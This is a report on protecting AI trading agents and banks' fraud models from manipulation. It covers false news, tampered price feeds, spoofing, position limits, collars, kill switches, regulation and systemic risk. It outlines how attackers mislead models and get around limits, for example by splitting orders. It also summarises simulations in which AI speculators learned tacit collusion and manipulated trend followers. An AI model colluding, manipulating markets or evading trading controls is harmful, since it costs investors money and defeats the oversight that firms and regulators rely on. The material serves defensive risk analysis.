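Even an agent that checks its sources will sometimes act on a false report, so its owner also needs controls that work when the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent manages an account of $20,000. A false report leads it to buy $16,000 of one company's shares, and the owner loses $800 when the truth comes out and the price falls by 5%. A cap of 10% of the account on each decision, which works even if nobody recognises the report as false, would have limited the purchase to $2,000 and the loss to $100.

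### Checking prices before the model reads them

A firm can take prices from two independent suppliers and stop trading when they disagree. This catches tampering with one feed, as well as ordinary faults. But two feeds rarely deliver the same price at the same instant, so the firm might ignore differences of less than 0.1%. The price-feed attack by Nehemya and colleagues described earlier controlled most forecasts with changes averaging about 0.02%, which would pass this check. Comparing individual trades is more precise, because two accurate feeds should report exactly the same price for the same trade, and even a difference of a penny reveals a problem.

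Comparing two data feeds cannot expose a spoofer, because the false orders are in the order book and appear in both feeds. The comparison also fails if both suppliers copy the same source. A tester can alter one feed by 0.02% and then by 1%, delay it, and cut it off, recording each time how long the program keeps trading.

The firm also has to decide what to use when a price is missing. The *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, recommends having a substitute ready, such as the last sale or the previous day's closing price. An attacker who can block a price feed could then make the program use an old price, so the firm should allow only small orders while it is using a substitute.

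Trading on stale prices can cause large losses even without an attacker. In October 2011, the US broker Knight Capital tested its backup systems over a weekend, and one of its desks kept using the test data to generate quotes on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million and had no way to check whether its systems were using stale data, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

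The simplest check for stale prices compares each price's timestamp with the current time. Some shares go an hour without trading, so the program should measure the time since the feed last sent any message, not since the last trade. An attacker who controls the feed can write false timestamps, which only a second feed would expose. Replaying Friday's data on Monday, first with the original timestamps and then with new ones, tests both cases.

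A firm can also reject implausible prices, such as any that differ by more than 5% from the previous price. This check catches typing errors and crude tampering but misses small changes, and it may stop the program during a real price crash. The tester should run the check on past days with sharp price moves and count the genuine prices it rejects.

### Limiting each order and the total position

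The 10% cap in the invented case applies to each decision, so an attacker can get around it by publishing more reports. The table assumes that every report is about the same company, the agent cannot borrow, and the price falls by 5% after the last purchase.

| Limits on the $20,000 account | Shares held after one report | Loss | Shares held after ten reports | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16,000 | $800 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
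| 10% per decision | $2,000 | $100 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% per decision and 20% per company | $2,000 | $100 | $4,000 | $200 |

An attacker could still fill the account by writing false reports about five companies, so the owner should also limit total purchases in a day. These limits reduce profits as well as losses. If a true report raises the price by 5%, the capped agent earns $100 instead of $800.

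Limiting sales is harder. Some of the models tested on false headlines sold their whole position, and a 10% cap would have limited each sale to $2,000. But if the headline is true, an owner of $16,000 of shares needs eight decisions to sell them all while the price falls.

Trading programs often split a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, expects firms to limit both and to check the running total of child orders against the parent. Otherwise, a program stuck in a loop could keep buying the same shares. ESMA also distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders but let them continue, from hard blocks, which traders cannot override. A hard block must also stop a trader from splitting a blocked order into pieces small enough to pass. For an AI agent, this means enforcing the limits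 in a separate program that the agent cannot change.

The tester should send orders just below and just above each limit, then a series of small orders that exceed the limit only when added together. FINRA also suggests trying a large order in a thinly traded or high-priced security. It found that some firms had set limits that were unreasonable for their type of business, or had no adequate procedures for reversing temporary increases. A reviewer can list the past month's temporary increases and check that each one was reversed.

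### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million because of a software error, with no attacker involved. The firm had installed new code on its order router, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on, so customers' orders started it again. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares without retesting the function, so the function no longer stopped when an order was filled.

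In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC found that the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably not have stopped any of them. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

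Knight relied on staff to watch a monitoring screen that did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but staff did not generally read such messages. While the router was still running, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function on those servers too.

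Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it could have revealed the error. Knight's earlier reviews had focused on whether existing controls worked, and after the 2011 loss it fixed only the system responsible. A reviewer should therefore also ask what would stop the orders if each part of the system failed. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, discussed below.

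### Price collars

A price collar blocks orders priced too far from a reference price. If a share trades at £10.00 and the collar is 2%, the firm's system blocks any buy order above £10.20. This prevents a program from pushing the price up by buying everything in a nearly empty order book. A collar would not stop the agent in the invented case, which paid the normal market price for shares it had no good reason to buy.

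If the reference is the latest trade, the collar moves with the program's own purchases. Five purchases, each at a price 1.9% above the last, would all pass a 2% collar and take the price from £10.00 to £10.99. If the reference stays at £10.00, the collar blocks the second purchase. FINRA recommends similarly comparing a series of child orders with the price when the firm sent the first. An attacker may also be able to move the reference. In the spoofing case described earlier, Mingran Wang's 100-share orders lowered the best offer in a thinly traded security by 4.6%.

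Knight had a price collar of 9.5%, but it did not apply to orders received before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the loss. FINRA still finds firms that exclude some types of order from their price controls. A tester should therefore submit a badly priced order of every type, both before the market opens and during the day.

### Asking a person to approve large orders

Requiring a person to approve orders above a set amount gives them time to check the news that prompted each order. The market recovered quickly from the false Associated Press tweet in 2013, so even a short wait could have prevented a sale near the bottom. But the approver may believe the same false report, or approve orders out of habit. An attacker can also avoid review by triggering several trades below the threshold, and the wait costs money when the report is true.

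ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor review their reasons. A firm can test its approvers by adding orders based on invented reports to their queue, in a system that cannot send those orders to the market. It should mix these with orders based on true reports, as when testing a news filter.

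FINRA has suggested that AI agents may need further oversight, including records of their actions and limits on the systems they can use, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

### Kill switches

A kill switch cancels a program's waiting orders. It should also block new ones, because a faulty program may replace the cancelled orders immediately. The switch cannot undo completed trades, so Knight would still have owned whatever it had bought before someone pressed it. Using it can also increase the risk. If a firm has bought shares and has an order waiting to sell futures as protection against a fall in price, cancelling that order leaves the firm unprotected.

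People may also be too slow to use the switch. EU rules require alerts within five seconds of an unexpected event, but in five seconds Knight's router made, on average, about 7,400 trades and added $12 million to the unwanted positions. The switch should therefore operate automatically when the program reaches a total limit, and staff should also be able to use it for problems the limits miss.

The tester should activate the kill switch while a program is sending orders at full speed in a test market, then check with each simulated exchange that no orders remain. The tester should repeat the test with one connection broken and with the person who normally operates the switch absent.

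### Halts by the exchange

Exchanges can pause trading when prices move too fast. In the United States, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down prevents a share from trading outside a band around its recent average price, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. The pause gives people time to check a report and buyers time to return. The system does not protect a firm that loses money while prices move normally, and nobody can sell on the exchange during the pause.

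Trading halts across the whole US market only when the S&P 500 falls by at least 7% in a day. The Dow fell by about 1% after the false tweet in 2013, so a similar hoax would not come close to triggering a halt.

A firm can test its trading program by simulating a halt after which trading reopens at a much lower price. The program should not treat the last price before the halt as current, or send a backlog of old orders when trading resumes. Exchanges can replay past trading days to check how often their price bands would have stopped false price moves and how often they would have stopped genuine ones.

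### What the US and EU rules require

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give customers access. The EU's technical standard, RTS 6, applies to investment firms that use algorithms to trade, and the UK has kept its own version. The table summarises the requirements in *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

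| Control | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | No specific check on price feeds | Test that programs process exchange data properly; compare the firm's records with those of exchanges and brokers |
| Order size | Reject orders above appropriate limits and apparent duplicates | Limit the value and volume of orders, the number of messages and repeated executions |
| Total exposure | Reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits | Set market and credit risk limits and block orders that endanger them |
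| Price | Reject orders outside appropriate price limits | Apply price collars to single orders and over a period |
| Human approval | Not specified | Required to release a blocked order, in exceptional cases and after a risk check |
| Kill switch | Not specified | Be able to cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately |
| Review | At least once a year, with certification by the chief executive | Once a year, including tests at twice the peak volumes of the past six months |

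Neither rule specifies numerical limits. The US rule requires brokers to keep direct and exclusive control of their financial limits, but these limits mainly protect the broker and the market. A $16,000 order from a $20,000 account could easily satisfy them, so the account's owner has to add the 10% cap.

ESMA's February 2026 briefing is guidance and does not change EU law. It followed a 2024 review, which found that most firms had controls on orders but that these were not always robust. ESMA says that a program which sets an order's price, size or timing is still covered by the rules even if a person approves the order. It also tells firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set limits, and to consider retesting a program after retraining its model. A series of small updates can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

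Separately, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires EU exchanges, among other duties, to have policies for managing volatility and suspending a member's access. In 2025, ESMA sent the Commission draft rules on how exchanges set trading halts and what they disclose about them, according to Markets Media's *ESMA Delivers Rules on Single Volume Cap, SIs, Circuit Breakers*.

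In 2026, the US SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* proposed abolishing a rule on routing orders to the best price. The market access rule refers to the routing rule only in an exception for brokers that route orders on behalf of an exchange.

CE Council's *Firm Element Focus* reports that FINRA has replaced its day-trading rules, including the $25,000 minimum for frequent day traders who use margin accounts, which let customers borrow. Under the new standards, accounts must hold enough money to match their exposure during the day. The old minimum restricted how often an agent with a $20,000 margin account could buy and resell shares on the same day, although it was not designed to stop misled agents.

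### When stopping makes matters worse

An attacker who knows about a control can trigger it on purpose. If a market maker stops quoting whenever its two feeds disagree, a rival who can delay one feed can take its business. In a thinly traded share, a few small orders may trigger a check on the best bid or offer. Under RTS 6, a program that reaches its limit on repeated executions stays off until a designated employee restarts it, so an attacker could keep it out of the market for longer when that employee is away.

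Triggering a trading stop deliberately is more expensive for an attacker if the stop depends on completed trades instead of quotes, because the attacker has to buy or sell real shares. The firm can also require two separate warning signs before it stops trading completely. If the same trader repeatedly profits from these stops, the firm's surveillance team should investigate.

A harder problem arises when many firms stop trading at once, because each firm protects itself but together they remove buyers when sellers most need them. Suppose ten market makers are each bidding for 1,000 shares, and someone wants to sell 6,000. The bids would normally cover the sale. But if a sudden fall in price has just made seven of the firms withdraw, the other three will buy only 3,000 shares at those prices, and the seller must accept less for the rest. This further fall in price may then trigger the remaining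 firms' limits.

RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down its programs without causing disorder, but it cannot fully test this because it does not know its rivals' limits. It can roughly estimate the effect in a simulated market by first giving every market maker the same limits as its own and then varying them. Firms that accept a supplier's default limits are more likely to stop at the same time.

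A firm can also reduce its trading in stages. At the first warning, a market maker might cut its orders by half, and at the second accept only trades that reduce its position. It would cancel all its orders only if its losses continued to grow. If the firm already owns shares, the second stage removes a buyer from the market, so a market maker that can bear the risk could keep a small bid in place until the final stage.

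## Judging whether misled models could destabilise the market

An attack on a trading model can cost its owner money without harming anyone else. For it to destabilise the whole market, five things would have to happen:

1. Someone misleads trading models at a cost they are willing to bear.
2. Many firms rely on similar models or data.
3. Those firms therefore make the same trade at the same time.
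4. The trades exceed what the market can absorb before safeguards stop them.
5. The losses reach institutions that others depend on.

The whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely step. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3%.

### The cost of misleading the models

False news is the cheapest way to mislead a model. In the tests described earlier, an attacker with a public account and no money changed most of an agent's decisions. Misleading a model through the order book costs more, and in two simulated markets the attackers who tried it lost money.

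Those losses would discourage a thief, but they might not deter an attacker with political aims. The Syrian Electronic Army, a political hacking group, claimed responsibility for the false Associated Press tweet of 2013. An attacker might also accept a loss in one market to gain in another. Suppose someone loses $1 million on false orders but has bet $500 million on a fall in a share index. If the index falls by 0.5%, the bet earns $2.5 million. However, a bet that size requires a lot of capital and leaves a record for investigators.

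Breaking into a news account or price feed may also be getting easier. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, noted in *Agents of change* that open-source AI models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones, and that attackers can get past their safeguards. The first step is therefore plausible, at least for text.

### How similar the models are

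Firms that use similar models tend to make mistakes at the same time, though not more often on average. Suppose each of ten firms has a 10% chance of being misled by a false report. On average, one firm will be misled, whether or not they share a model. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least eight are misled is about 1 in 2.7 million. If all ten use the same model in the same way, it is 1 in 10.

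Real firms fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody has published a good measure of where. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of heavy reliance on a few outside technology providers. Outside suppliers also provide more than half of the most important AI systems at UK financial firms, but most of those systems are unrelated to trading.

The evidence from the experiments described earlier is mixed. The price-feed attack transferred well between networks, but those networks shared training data and features. Newer language models gave different answers about whether to sell in response to the 2013 hoax. Firms also add their own data, instructions and position limits, which should make their decisions differ more than their models do.

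According to Breeden, trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. This makes a sudden wave of automated orders less likely. But if analysts at ten firms read summaries from the same model, a false claim could still lead all ten firms to sell, though more slowly than if the model placed the orders. Firms that use different models may also receive the same false claim if they buy the same news feed.

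### Whether similar models trade together

In August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares with mathematical models suffered huge losses within days. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple, similar strategy. They suggested that one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, which moved prices against funds with similar holdings, and that those funds then cut their own positions, causing further losses. The simulated strategy recovered sharply on 10 August. The episode is good evidence that one firm's trades can cause losses at many others when their models are similar, although no attacker was involved.

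A misled model may not be able to trade, because it must usually own a share before selling it and needs money to buy one. Other traders can also profit by taking the opposite side. If a false report cuts a share's price from £10.00 to £9.50, anyone who knows the report is false can buy at £9.50 and wait for the price to recover.

That protection depends on someone being confident enough to buy. A trader who is 80% sure the report is false, but thinks the price will fall to £7.00 if it is true, should expect to lose £0.10 a share by buying (0.8 × £0.50 − 0.2 × £2.50 = −£0.10), and so would do better to wait.

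The Bank of England is studying how AI agents behave in these conditions. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported in April that the tests would focus on herding that could amplify a sell-off. Breeden said the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. The simulations, called Project Logos, use AI agents as portfolio managers. A useful test would vary the shared model, the shared data and the agents' instructions separately, because herding caused by each would need a different remedy.

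### AI speculators that exploit trend followers

AI traders could also cause instability by manipulating other investors. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein's 2026 work is about AI speculators that manipulate trend-following investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

Economists described a similar process long before AI trading. In *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) modelled speculators who respond to good news by buying more than it justifies, because they expect the rising price to attract trend followers to whom they can later sell. The price therefore rises too far before it falls back.

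Suppose speculators buy 10,000 shares at an average of £10.05, raising the price from £10.00 to £10.10. Trend followers then buy 30,000 shares, including the speculators' 10,000, at an average of £10.25. The speculators gain £2,000. If the price returns to £10.00, the trend followers lose £7,500.

Dou and Goldstein had already studied AI speculators with Yan Ji in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In its simulated market, the speculators have some information about an asset's value and learn by trial and error how much to trade. They trade alongside investors who do not respond to this information, others who trade at random, and a market maker who sets the price. The speculators cannot communicate and have no instructions to cooperate.

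The trading algorithms nevertheless learned to earn more than they would have under competition, in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, they held back their orders and punished one another if the price moved as though someone had traded too aggressively. When there was more noise, they could become cautious because of a flaw in their learning. If an aggressive order lost money through bad luck, the algorithm treated it as a poor choice and stopped trying it. If all the speculators learned with the same flaw, they all traded less aggressively and profited.

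The AI speculators in these studies cause the harm themselves, whereas an outside attacker deceives someone else's model with false orders, data or news. Trend followers who buy after a manipulated rise are responding to real prices and completed trades, so input validation and a second price feed would not protect them. Firms and regulators would have to detect the problem from the speculators' behaviour, for instance by running a speculator's algorithm in a simulated market with and without trend followers and comparing its trades and profits. The simulations show that such behaviour can arise, but not how often it does in real markets.

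### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes. They recovered most of that latest drop almost as quickly. Staff at the SEC and CFTC reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2.32 p.m., an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders bought many of the contracts but soon began reselling them, largely to one another. This raised volume, so the program sold faster.

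Suppose a program sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, it sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 20,000, it sells 1,800, even though no new investor wants to buy. The extra volume misleads the program about demand, although nobody is attacking it.

The value of buy orders waiting in the futures market fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2.45 p.m., the exchange automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Many share traders had also withdrawn, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of minutes earlier. Exchanges and regulators later cancelled those trades.

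The report blamed the large sale and the lack of buyers, and did not mention spoofing. But in 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader working from his parents' house near London. They alleged that on the day of the crash he used a program to keep up to about $200 million of sell orders a few price levels above the best offer. The program repeatedly moved the orders to stop them from trading. At times, they made up more than 20% of all visible sell orders. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

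Sarao's plea did not settle how much he had contributed to the crash. The CFTC argued that his orders helped to create the imbalance between sellers and buyers that preceded it. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) examined detailed order-book data, found it highly unlikely that his spoofing had caused the crash, and concluded that the data fitted the regulators' original explanation. Sarao switched off the program a few minutes before the worst of the fall, and used similar methods on many other days without causing a crash.

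These findings do not rule out a smaller effect. Suppose there were sell orders worth $800 million, of which $200 million were false, and buy orders worth $400 million. The imbalance would be (400 − 800)/1,200, or −0.33. Without the false orders it would be −0.20, so sell orders would still exceed buy orders, but by less. Nobody can rerun the day without Sarao's orders to find out whether that difference mattered.

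The crash strongly suggests that a market can run short of buyers within minutes, but it is only weak evidence that an outsider can cause this at will. The dispute also matters to investigations of future crashes, because finding a manipulator in the data does not prove that the manipulator caused the crash.

### How much $160 million could move prices

Suppose a false report leads 10,000 accounts to buy the same share, each with a $16,000 order, the size used earlier. The orders total $160 million. The table compares this total with a normal day's trading in the shares of two invented companies. The larger company's shares trade about as much as those of some of the biggest US companies.

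| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Normal trading in a day | $10 billion | $5 million |
| $160 million as a share of that trading | 1.6% | 3,200% |
| The same accounts, each limited to $2,000 | 0.2% | 400% |
| Accounts needed to reach 10% of a day's trading | 62,500 | 32 |

A common rule of thumb estimates the price change as

daily volatility × √(size of the orders ÷ normal daily trading),

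where daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change. If that is 2% for the large company, the orders would move its price by about 2% × √0.016, or 0.25%. The effect could be larger if all the orders arrived in the same minute, because $160 million is more than six minutes' normal trading. Even then, the price would probably recover quickly once other traders noticed that nothing had happened to the company.

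The orders for the small company's shares equal 32 days' trading, so the agents could not buy that many at anything near the normal price. The exchange would probably halt trading before most of the orders were filled. But an attacker who already owned shares would need only a few dozen misled accounts to make a profit. Manipulating small companies' shares this way could harm many investors without threatening the financial system.

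Matching the $4.1 billion sale of 2010 would take about 256,000 accounts, each placing a $16,000 order. Robinhood's roughly 150,000 agent accounts could place only about $2.4 billion of such orders, and they do not all use the same model.

Knight Capital's 2012 error left the firm with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, over 40 times the $160 million. According to the SEC's order, Knight's trading contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks affected. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The market as a whole kept working even though individual prices were badly distorted.

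All these comparisons assume a reasonably calm market. Orders worth $160 million are small next to $10 billion of daily trading, but large next to the $58 million of buy orders left in the futures market at the worst point in 2010. An attacker who waited for a day like that could do more damage with the same number of accounts. Regulators should therefore test how misled models would affect a market already short of buyers.

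### How losses could reach other institutions

The damage from the attack on the large company's shares would be modest if spread over 10,000 accounts. If each account lost 5% of its $16,000, the total loss would be $8 million, or $800 per account. A broker that lent to these customers would still be safe in most cases. If a customer paid $10,000 of the $16,000 and borrowed the rest, the shares would have to fall by more than 62.5% before they were worth less than the loan.

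A single trading firm that has borrowed heavily is a greater danger. *Frenemies at the gates*, a Bank of England speech by Jackson, describes how firms that trade with their own money depend on banks to settle and finance their trades. Some banks also stand between these firms and the clearing house, which guarantees that both sides of a trade are paid. If a trading firm suddenly loses more than it owns, its bank may have to cover the rest.

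Archegos, a private investment firm, caused losses of this sort in 2021. It had used several banks to make large bets on a few shares, and when those shares fell it could not pay what it owed. The banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. Nobody had misled Archegos's models, but the banks would have lost just as much if a false report had caused a lasting fall in the same shares.

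Prices usually recover sooner when a false report caused the fall, because people find out the truth. Neither the flash crash nor Knight's error brought down a large bank. Investors put $400 million into Knight within a week, and a rival later merged with it. But a price recovery helps only those who still own the shares. If a bank demands more money at the bottom of the market and its client has to sell, that client's loss is permanent.

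The last step therefore depends more on how much the misled firms have borrowed than on how many models are misled. A supervisor could ask each bank which trading clients would be unable to pay after a 10% fall lasting one hour, and how many of those clients also use other banks.

### What officials warned about in 2026

In her June speech, Breeden said her most immediate concern was AI's growing ability to carry out cyber attacks. She wanted authorities to assume that attacks disrupting several firms at once had become more likely. Such attacks might include tampering with a trading firm's data, but she mostly discussed software weaknesses and the rush to repair them. She separately warned that, even without an attacker, AI agents could amplify price swings in markets already under stress if they reacted in the same way to the same triggers.

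*Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), a speech that US Federal Reserve governor Barr gave on 16 November, came closest to the five-step argument. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data could react alike. Manipulated inputs or a shared flaw in the models could then disrupt markets more widely. He added that firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading.

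Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, is more concerned about what trading models might learn to do on their own. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) discussed how AI models could threaten financial stability. He was concerned that they might learn to profit by making a shock worse (Milliken, 2024, *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*). In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). His warning about collusion fits the simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji better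 than it fits an attack by an outsider.

The committee published the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on 26 November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee worried that agents could respond to similar information and move deposits or investments quickly, causing harm even if each agent worked as intended. The committee thought the use of such agents in systemically important functions was limited so far. Early coverage also focused on a different danger, with Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) describing the Bank's concern about the borrowing that pays for the AI boom, including more than $305 billion of bonds it expected large technology firms to issue that year.

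Apart from Barr's remark about manipulated inputs, the warnings about trading mostly concern correlated behaviour. Attacks and correlated behaviour share the second and third steps, so making firms' models less alike would help with both. However, an attacker can choose the day when buyers are scarcest, while models that behave alike without an attack may do so on a quiet day.

### Proposals for market-wide limits

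Breeden suggested exploring three measures: making markets resilient enough for AI agents, building public policy aims into the agents' objectives, and creating a market-wide equivalent of a circuit breaker or kill switch, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called in September for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, as Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*.

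Exchanges already halt trading after large price moves, whatever the cause. A limit on AI trading alone would require a way to identify AI orders, and stopping those orders could remove buyers as well as sellers. Suppose traders want to sell 10,000 shares and buy 6,000, and AI agents account for 6,000 of the sales and 4,800 of the purchases. Stopping the agents leaves sales of 4,000 and purchases of 1,200. Unmatched sales fall from 4,000 to 2,800, but the ratio of shares for sale to shares wanted rises from about 1.7 to 3.3.

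A gradual limit might avoid some of this. The exchange could first slow the agents' orders, then allow only those that reduce an agent's position, as a single firm can. It would also have to prevent attackers from triggering the switch. Project Logos could compare these designs before any exchange adopts one.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, has 12 practices for responsible AI adoption that cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management, according to Business Quarter. These would help firms find weaknesses in their own models, but a firm that follows all 12 may still not know that its rivals would make the same trade. Only an authority that can see many firms' positions and suppliers could check for that.

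### Whether mass evasion of fraud controls could threaten a bank

When criminals evade fraud controls, each false approval moves money out of the bank or its customers' accounts. Unlike some losses from a misled trading model, that money will not come back if market prices recover. But each theft needs one account to steal from and another to receive the money, so the attack is harder to expand than one that misleads trading models with a false news report.

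A hypothetical large bank normally loses £100 million a year to fraud, makes £2 billion in annual profit and has £10 billion of capital to absorb losses. If criminals found a weakness that multiplied its fraud losses by 100 for a month, it would lose about £833 million. That equals about 42% of the year's profit, or about 8% of its capital if it had no other income. This would be a disaster for customers and managers, but the bank would survive.

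A small payment firm has less protection. If its normal fraud losses are £2 million a year and its capital is £20 million, the same attack would cost it £16.7 million, or 83% of its capital. Several small firms could get into trouble at once if they bought their fraud model from the same supplier. Each firm should estimate how long it could survive if that model stopped working, and a supervisor should find out how many firms use it.

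A bank would not normally let such an attack continue for a month. It could lower its alert threshold, ask for more authentication, or block new payees. These measures would protect its capital but inconvenience honest customers, and if many banks had to take them at once, people might struggle to pay rent or wages. For cyber attacks generally, Breeden asks whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as under Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme. A simpler way for a bank to prepare for a compromised fraud model would be to keep a second model that uses different features, and practise switching to it.

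Loss of confidence could do more harm than the theft. On 9 March 2023, customers of the US lender Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, for reasons unrelated to fraud. If customers of the invented bank, which has deposits of £100 billion, tried to withdraw the same share in a day after hearing about a month of fraud, they would ask for £25 billion, 30 times what the criminals had stolen.

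AI agents could make such a run faster. Barr warned that they might notice signs of financial strain and move customers' deposits automatically. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), a Chinese-language report of his speech, says this could happen within minutes. An attacker might therefore start a run with a false report of fraud, without evading any fraud controls. Deposit insurance gives most households less reason to withdraw their money, but more than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. Barr called for checks that the customer had agreed to each specific action, and some institutions already restrict outside agents' access to accounts. Delaying unusually large automated withdrawals would also give customers time to check whether a report of fraud was true.

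Undetected laundering seldom costs a bank money immediately, but its discovery can. In February 2018, the US Treasury accused ABLV, a Latvian bank, of making money laundering a pillar of its business, and proposed cutting it off from the US financial system. Customers withdrew their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail. The accusation concerned the bank's own conduct, so the case is weak evidence about banks that criminals deceive. A bank that can show regulators how it tested its detector, and what it did about the weaknesses it found, would have a better chance of keeping its access to dollars.
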